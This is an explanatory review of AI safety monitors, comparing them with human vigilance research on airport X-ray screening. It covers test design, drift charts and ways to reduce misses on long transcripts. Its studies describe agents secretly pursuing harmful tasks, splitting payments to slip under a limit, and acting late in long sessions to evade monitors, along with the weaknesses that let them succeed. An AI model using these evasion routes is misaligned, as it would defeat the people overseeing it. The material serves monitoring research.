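A seeded positive is a known harmful case that a tester places among ordinary ones to see whether the monitor catches it. Airports have used them for more than twenty years in a system called threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message showing whether they caught it.

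Airports project images of threats into the X-rays of about 1–4% of bags, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). This makes threats less rare, which is meant to improve detection, and provides a hit rate for each screener.

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared two versions of threat image projection. For hold baggage, where screeners don't see the real bags, the software can show prepared images of whole bags. The test library combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags and also included every bag without a bomb, so the false alarm rate could be measured directly. In cabin baggage, an alarm on a bag without a projected image might be a correct detection of a real threat, so the software can't simply count it as a false alarm.

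The difficulty of the images also affects how reliable the scores are. In cabin baggage screening, almost every screener scored so high that scores from odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. In hold baggage screening, where the images were harder and more standardised, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. Easy seeded cases would also fail to separate good AI monitors from mediocre ones, because both would catch nearly all of them.

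Researchers have also used projected images to measure the vigilance decrement at work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research organisation, describes a checkpoint study in which hit rates began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. EU rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. In Buser's four-month field study, screeners at a European airport worked for up to an hour at a time, and their hit rate fell only when they checked many images per minute. They sent slightly fewer bags for manual search as time went on, which is consistent with a stricter threshold.

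Seeded cases can become less informative with repeated use. Over four years at one airport, the average hit rate on projected images rose and the scores became less useful for telling screeners apart. Buser calculated that a reliable score required 92 images per screener at the start and 205 at the end, and recommended replacing some of the images regularly, for example 10% a year. A monitor with fixed weights doesn't learn from the test, but if its developers keep adjusting the prompt until it does well on the same cases, its score will rise even if it gets no better at catching new attacks.

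### How seeded positives can mislead

Artificial cases may be easier than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In one, for example, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was added to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was added to a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that hit rates on projected images probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

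Such scores can still be useful for comparisons. Many airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser found that screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to pass covert tests, although the average hit rate was lower in those tests. An AI company could run a similar check by having an agent attempt real attacks in an isolated copy of its systems, then comparing the monitor's hit rate on those attacks with its hit rate on inserted ones.

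Seeding also raises the apparent base rate, which can improve the performance it is supposed to measure. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation in which people watched several surveillance cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when there were only two threats, but 25% when there were 25.

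Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied this effect in more detail by asking participants to look for a T or an O among similar letters. (Their "probe trials" are trials with seeded targets, unrelated to the probes that read a model's internal activity.) Adding seeded targets made participants better at finding the unannounced ones, but when every seeded target was a T, they got no better at finding an O. In a further experiment, the benefit did not depend on feedback, so Becker and colleagues attribute it mainly to participants' impression that targets had become more common.

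A monitor could carry an impression from one transcript to the next if it judges many in one conversation, but not if it judges each in a separate call. The people who review its flags could too. If all the seeded cases involve data theft, the reviewers might become better at recognising data theft but not sabotage.

Seeding changes the share of flags that are correct, even if it doesn't affect the monitor. In the first section's example, only about one in 1,100 of the monitor's flags was correct, but about 65% would be if 2% of the cases were harmful.

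### Other flaws in a test

Adding text to a transcript can leave a visible join, and the monitor may react to the join instead of the length. Researchers can put a similar join in the short transcripts and the harmless twins, or they can take a naturally long session with a harmful action and shorten it by removing irrelevant text.

Padding a transcript with a different kind of work creates a similar problem. Putting a week of web design before a database task changes the topic and the mix of tools as well as the length. The padding in some of Yang and colleagues' transcripts had this effect.

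Performance on artificial cases may not carry over to human-written ones. Mishra and colleagues found that two guardrail models were nearly perfect on generated conversations. On human-written conversations, Llama Guard 3's AUC fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.997. But the harmful and harmless human-written conversations came from different collections, so differences in style could have raised or lowered the scores.

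A test can be unsound even if another language model has checked its labels. Xu's first benchmark for data leaks had 40 hand-written cases, and the transcripts were not supposed to show whether a personal detail belonged to the user or to another customer. Two leading language models reviewed and approved all 40.

In 25 of the 28 cases where the two values could be ranked, the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore do better than guessing by flagging high values, without understanding leaks.

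Xu rebuilt the benchmark by drawing both values at random from the same pool, which overturned three findings. One model that had seemed impossible to improve reached 79%. Reasoning, which had appeared to make monitors worse, now made them better. Monitors given the correct value but no rule for using it fell from 90% to 68.2%. Xu concludes that agreement between models is not evidence that a benchmark is sound. A researcher can catch some of these flaws with a simple program that uses only features such as length, position or the size of a number. If the program can separate harmful cases from harmless ones, a monitor can also do so without assessing the harm.

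Tests can also be shorter than the sessions the monitor will read in practice, as Martin and Roger objected about earlier benchmarks. A good result at 100,000 tokens is weak evidence about performance at 800,000. If the longest sessions are too expensive to test, the developer should at least report what share of real traffic they make up.

### A control chart for drift

Results vary a little from one check to the next even if nothing has changed. A control chart helps a developer separate this ordinary variation from a real decline. The developer plots the hit rate at each check and draws limits around the baseline rate p. For n new cases per check, the usual limits are three standard deviations either side:

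p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With a baseline hit rate of 95% and 140 new harmful cases per check, the lower limit is 89.5%, so catching 125 or fewer cases triggers a warning. The monitor would normally catch about 133. An unchanged monitor would trigger a warning about once in 200 checks. If its hit rate fell to 85%, the next check would trigger a warning about 94% of the time. If it fell to 90%, the chance of a warning would be about 43% at any one check, and the chance of at least one warning in four checks would be about 90%.

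Slow drift can stay within the limits for a long time, so developers can add a second rule, such as treating eight results in a row below the baseline as a warning.

These limits are too wide for a frozen set, because the transcripts are the same each time and the results vary only because of randomness in the monitor's answers. The developer can instead have the monitor judge the set twenty times at the start and calculate the standard deviation of the results. If the monitor catches 133 cases on average, with a standard deviation of one, a later count of 129 is already a warning.

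The developer should chart false alarms separately, to tell a stricter threshold from lost discrimination. The share of all traffic that the monitor flags is also easy to plot, since this requires no labels. That chart would clearly show a large threshold shift, like the one that cut a probe's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.06% after a model update, but it would not clearly show a sudden inability to detect attacks. If the monitor in the first section's example missed all ten of the harmful actions in a million, instead of missing one of them, its flags would fall only from about 10,009 to 10,000.

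## What reduces the decline

The best-supported ways to reduce misses in long transcripts give the monitor less text to judge at once. A developer can split the transcript into pieces, or have one model extract the relevant facts and another judge them. Repeated checks during a session can also help, but they cost more and create more opportunities for false alarms. Reminders have helped only with obvious harm, and extra training has mostly helped with cases that resemble the training data.

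### Shorter readings

Splitting a transcript makes any harmful passage a larger share of what the monitor reads. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tested whether that share matters. When they surrounded a harmful item with harmless text, the guardrails' average hit rate fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful item, it fell from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore caused most of the loss, but about a third of it remained without dilution.

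One remedy is to have the guardrail check the whole text first. If it finds nothing, it usually checks the text again in chunks of 64 to 512 words, and flags the whole text if it judges any chunk unsafe. Across six guardrails, this raised the average F1 from 65 to 82. Between the shortest and longest texts, F1 fell from 83 to 40 without chunks, but only from 85 to 79 with them. Two guardrails that already performed fairly well on long texts gained almost nothing on average across five benchmarks.

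Each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. A text of 32,768 words contains 64 chunks of 512 words. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag 47% of harmless texts of that length. More than half of the items in the main test were harmful, so false alarms had little effect on F1. In real traffic, where harm is rare, they could outweigh the benefit of catching more harmful texts.

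Fixed chunks can also split a harmful passage. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guardrail that reads overlapping windows instead. If each window is W tokens long and starts s tokens after the previous one, any passage of up to W − s tokens appears whole in at least one window. With W at 2,000 and s at 1,000, the limit is 1,000 tokens, but the guardrail reads almost everything twice. This takes extra time, so the method suits background checks better than checks that keep the user waiting.

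Overlapping windows don't help if the evidence is far apart. In one violation that Yang and colleagues tested, an agent makes three payments of $3,100 instead of one prohibited payment of $9,500. If the payments fall in three different windows, each window shows one ordinary payment.

Another way to shorten the input is to show the monitor only the latest steps. Felicia and colleagues tried this with their language-model monitor:

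| Earlier steps shown | Early intervention rate | Hit rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 58% | 0.51 seconds |
| 3 | 56% | 60% | 0.62 seconds |
| 5 | 59% | 62% | 0.71 seconds |
| All | 55% | 60% | 0.85 seconds |

They conclude that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal, but the evidence is weak. The sessions had at most 20 steps, so even the full history was short. The monitor detected roughly 390 harmful sessions in each condition, and with that many, a four-point gap would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The test suggests that five earlier steps are enough when the violation happens at one identifiable step.

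Discarding the wrong text makes a monitor miss more harmful items than discarding nothing. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the harmful item, the average hit rate of six guardrails rose from 48% to 70%. When they kept the same amount of randomly chosen filler instead, the rate fell to 24%. A monitor like auto mode also needs the record of what the user authorised, which may be hundreds of steps back.

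Developers who can modify the model can sharpen its attention instead of shortening its input. Chen and colleagues took the attention heads that best picked out harmful text and divided their relevance scores by a number below 1, which widens the lead of the highest-scoring tokens. In the earlier example of dilution, a token with a 10-point lead over 800,000 irrelevant tokens gets 2.7% of the weight. Dividing the scores by 0.7 increases its lead to 14.3 points and its share to 67%. Sharpening attention raised the six guardrails' average F1 from 65 to 76 with little extra computation. Developers who rent a model through another company's interface usually can't make this change.

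### Checking during the session

Martin and Roger also had monitors judge a session at several points, each time reading everything up to that point. More frequent checks helped because the monitor could see a harmful action while it was still near the end of the text. But they don't reduce the amount of text before the action, which was enough by itself to multiply misses in Martin and Roger's padded transcripts. An agent that waits until late in a long session to act harmfully could therefore still be more likely to escape detection.

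Rereading the whole session is expensive. Suppose that a session has 500 actions of 1,000 tokens each. A check after every kth action reads

1,000 × k × (1 + 2 + … + 500/k)

tokens in total. Checking after every action means reading about 125 million tokens, 250 times as many as one pass at the end.

Caching reduces the cost. The provider stores the results of processing a text, so a later call that begins with exactly the same text has to process only what is new. The table assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price:

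| Schedule | Tokens read | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole session, once at the end | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Whole session, every 50th action | 2.75 million | 0.7 million |
| Whole session, every action | 125 million | 13 million |
| Current action and the five before it, every action | 3 million | 3 million |

Caching saves nothing on the last schedule because the start of the text changes at every check. Caching also doesn't help the monitor read better, since it still has to find the relevant lines among all the earlier ones. Checking every 50th action takes little compute, but the agent can take up to 49 more actions after a harmful one before the monitor sees it.

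Time can be a tighter limit than money. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that takes around 10 seconds per check to detect prompt injection, in which hostile text hijacks an agent. At that rate, checking all 500 actions would add about 83 minutes. The paper recommends checking only risky actions, such as shell commands, and reading only the most recent outside material. If 7.2% of actions needed review, as in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the delay would be about six minutes.

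A cheap first filter saves money only if it makes few mistakes. In one design that Felicia and colleagues tested, a pattern-matching program settled 74% of steps and sent the rest to a language model. But on their separate test set, this design had a hit rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 44%, compared with 95% and 6% for the language model alone.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check independently has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, ten checks will flag about 1% of harmless sessions and 500 checks will flag 39%. The real increase would be smaller, because successive checks read much of the same text and a monitor that passed it once will probably pass it again.

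Monitors that judge an unfinished session often flag it too soon. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) covers harmful tasks broken into smaller steps. With a budget for auditing 10% of sessions, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful ones, but their scores for timing were only 0.14 to 0.50. Nearly all of the shortfall came from flags before the harm began, often on preparatory steps. Some of these flags could be useful warnings, but most of the models also flagged 28% to 48% of matching sessions in which the agent refused to do the harmful part.

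### Reminders

Martin and Roger found that their models could identify an obvious harmful action when the transcript stopped right after it, so they tried inserting, after every tool call, a reminder to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped monitors find obvious actions but not the subtler MonitorBench ones with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. Adding 500 reminders of 30 tokens each would lengthen a 500,000-token session by only 3%.

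Norman Mackworth's telephone message improved detection, but his advance briefing did not. A reminder inside a transcript is more like the telephone message because it comes close to the event. Neither the briefing nor the reminder gives any information about the event. A reminder can prompt a monitor to check a suspicious command again, but it doesn't explain why a plausible change to a firewall is dangerous.

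### Extracting the facts first

Yang and colleagues split the monitor's work between two models. The first reads the full transcript and writes a ledger, a short factual record of the relevant events. Its instructions describe the task neutrally, as parsing a log. The second reads only the ledger and scores it for suspicion.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap had almost vanished beyond 50,000 tokens, but the ledger restored it to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. The ledger helped all seven models catch an agent that ignored a spending restriction, though the weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

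The comparison favours the ledger because Yang and colleagues wrote separate extraction instructions for each of the four violations but gave the ordinary monitor only a general description of suspicious behaviour. Some of the gain may therefore come from the more specific instructions. A fairer test would give the same instructions to a monitor that reads the whole transcript.

The ledger also lost some of the evidence about split payments. Its neutral wording stopped the models from refusing to answer, but in some cases the second model gave the harmful transcripts low scores. The second model cannot recover what the first leaves out, so it cannot tell from a list of three payments that the agent was avoiding a limit unless the ledger also records the limit.

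*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) examines where two-stage monitors fail. In these monitors, one model selects suspicious steps from the transcript, and a second judges only those steps. The study tested six inexpensive models on 1,037 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a hidden harmful task. The test set's creators had refined the attacks to make them hard to detect.

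In a sample of 1,200 misses, the monitor overlooked the harmful action entirely in 621. In another 545, it described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score. The remaining 34 were partial detections.

Ben-Levi and colleagues then used ordinary software to add hints to the transcript. One kind of hint links steps that involve the same file, such as writing a program, making it executable and running it much later. Other hints mark security-sensitive commands and actions that the user's request did not cover. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the hints raised the hit rate for five of the six monitors, by up to 19 percentage points. With the hints, the monitors rarely overlooked the harmful action, but only about a quarter of the earlier misses became correct detections. In most of the remaining misses, the monitor found the action but judged it acceptable or underrated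 it. Anthropic found a similar pattern in auto mode's misses.

Using a stronger judge helps more than using a stronger searcher. Replacing only the judge, the second model, gave 84% to 91% of the improvement from replacing both, while replacing only the searcher gave at most 21%. Averaging five scores from the judge also helped, raising the hit rate from 51% to 60% with Qwen3.6-Flash.

Warnings about how an agent might try to deceive the monitor had mixed effects. A sceptically worded warning raised GPT-5.4-mini's hit rate from 43% to 60% at the same false alarm rate. GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 18% to 14%, but with 200 harmful sessions, that drop could be due to chance. Unlike a general reminder, these warnings gave the monitor specific reasons to doubt an innocent explanation.

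These sessions did not vary systematically in length, so the results show how to catch difficult attacks but not how to stop a decline. Even the best monitor with hints missed almost half of the attacks in the full test while flagging one harmless session in twenty.

### Compressed transcripts and checklists

A developer can also train a model to compress a transcript into numbers rather than a ledger of words. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to represent a whole transcript as 16 vectors, or lists of numbers. A second model reads the full transcript with these vectors added at the end, so it can still check details that the compression lost.

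As the text grew to more than 8,000 words, this method's score on a long-text safety benchmark fell from about 79% to 76%, while the score of a rival method that updates a written memory during the session fell from about 78% to 55%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a running memory has to discard early clues before anyone can tell whether they matter. But 8,000 words is only about 11,000 tokens, and nobody has shown that the advantage lasts at half a million tokens. The method also doesn't reduce how much the second model reads, and people can't inspect the vectors to see why the method flagged something.

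Search agents face a related problem. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that long contexts led four models to give up or settle too early for uncertain answers. Managing the context and filtering out answers that showed signs of this problem both helped. A monitor that gave up early would probably report finding no harm, so its failure would look like an ordinary miss.

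Explicit checklists address omissions more directly. In the code-auditing task from *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts*, an agent passed all ten runs with a detailed external checklist, but only five of ten with a general instruction to check its own work. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The agent was auditing software, not monitoring another agent, but a monitor with many rules could overlook some in the same way.

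Felicia and colleagues tested a similar approach on a monitor by giving it more detailed instructions. When they asked only whether each step was safe, the hit rate was 52% and the false alarm rate was 44%. When the instructions listed the types of violation and gave examples, the rates were 62% and 36%. By the usual formula, d′ rose from 0.2 to 0.7, so discrimination improved but remained poor. Asking the model to reason first added only two percentage points to the hit rate and took almost three times as long.

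A checklist covers only the harms its author thought of. It also doesn't prevent the decline in every model. The performance of two of the seven monitors Xu tested collapsed in long sessions, even though they had a precise rule to follow.

### Training

Models may struggle with long transcripts because they have seen too few of them in training, so Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on contexts of 65,000 tokens. One training set consisted of real transcripts with a harmful one-line command inserted. Training on it greatly improved detection of similar inserted commands, but did not improve detection on the padded MonitorBench transcripts by a statistically significant amount.

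The other set was mock records, such as a company spending log with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. Training on these helped slightly with inserted commands but made the model worse on MonitorBench. More varied logs did not solve the problem.

The inserted commands had nothing to do with the surrounding work, so the model could learn to look for whatever seemed out of place. That strategy helps little against an action that fits the task. The mock logs probably taught the model to compare uniform records with a fixed rule, which is easier than working out what a command would do and whether the user wanted it. Still, training can reduce at least some of the decline on long inputs, as shown by the improvement on inserted commands and the large improvement in Kramár and colleagues' probe after training on long prompts.

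A newer attempt, *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses more varied training data. It trained a small, 4-billion-parameter monitor on 8,796 records of models' written reasoning that covered 11 kinds of behaviour, including deception, sabotage and privacy leaks. Each example came with a description of what to look for, so the monitor learned to follow different instructions instead of detecting one kind of harm.

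During training, the monitor read long records in overlapping windows, and each record's overall score was the average of its two highest window scores. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the record scores 0.5. Compared with a rule that flags the whole record if any window looks unsafe, averaging reduces the effect of a single false alarm, but it also reduces the effect of a harmful passage that appears in only one window.

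Yan and colleagues scored monitors by multiplying the hit rate by the share of harmless cases they let pass. With a specific description of what to look for, their small trained monitor averaged 70 out of 100, and the best of four much larger prompted models averaged 68. With a broad description, the scores were 67 and 55. A small trained monitor can therefore perform at least as well as much larger models, especially when the description is broad.

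The trained monitor still did worse than Grok 4.6 when given a broad description of sabotage, scoring 66 to Grok's 98. These averages combine records of different lengths, so they cannot show whether the training reduced a decline. A convincing test would be to train a monitor on long transcripts with many kinds of harm, then evaluate it on attacks, tasks and lengths that the training left out.

### Matching the remedy to the decline

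Different kinds of decline need different remedies:

| Kind of decline | Remedies with some evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor overlooks a harmful passage in a long transcript | Chunks, overlapping windows, checks during the session | More false alarms and higher cost |
| The evidence is spread across a long transcript | Extracting facts first, linking related steps | The judge never sees facts that the first stage omits |
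| The monitor notices the harm but excuses it | A stronger judge, averaged scores, specific warnings | Warnings may not help weak models |
| The threshold has shifted | Resetting it for each input length or model version | Requires new labelled cases |
| Earlier verdicts affect the next one | A separate call for each item | The monitor rereads its instructions every time |
| The traffic or the underlying model has changed | Retraining, or resetting the threshold if only the scores have moved | Training on one kind of change may not help with another |

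Rest is the human remedy with the clearest machine counterpart, which is giving the monitor a fresh context. This completely removes the influence of earlier verdicts, and Martin and Roger's monitors caught far more harmful actions when they read the same transcripts without padding. But unlike a rested person, a monitor with a fresh context has no record of what happened before the break except what the developer passes on.

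Splitting a transcript into chunks makes the signal stronger relative to its background, much as turning up the volume does in a listening task. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback gave people a better threshold for detecting rare ones, while the developer of a probe can change its threshold directly.

People who practiced for several hundred trials stopped showing a decline. Fine-tuning is a weaker counterpart to practice, and has mainly helped prompted monitors with attacks like those in the training data. Nobody appears to have shown that planting known harmful cases among a monitor's inputs makes it better at finding other ones. Caffeine has no equivalent for AI monitors.
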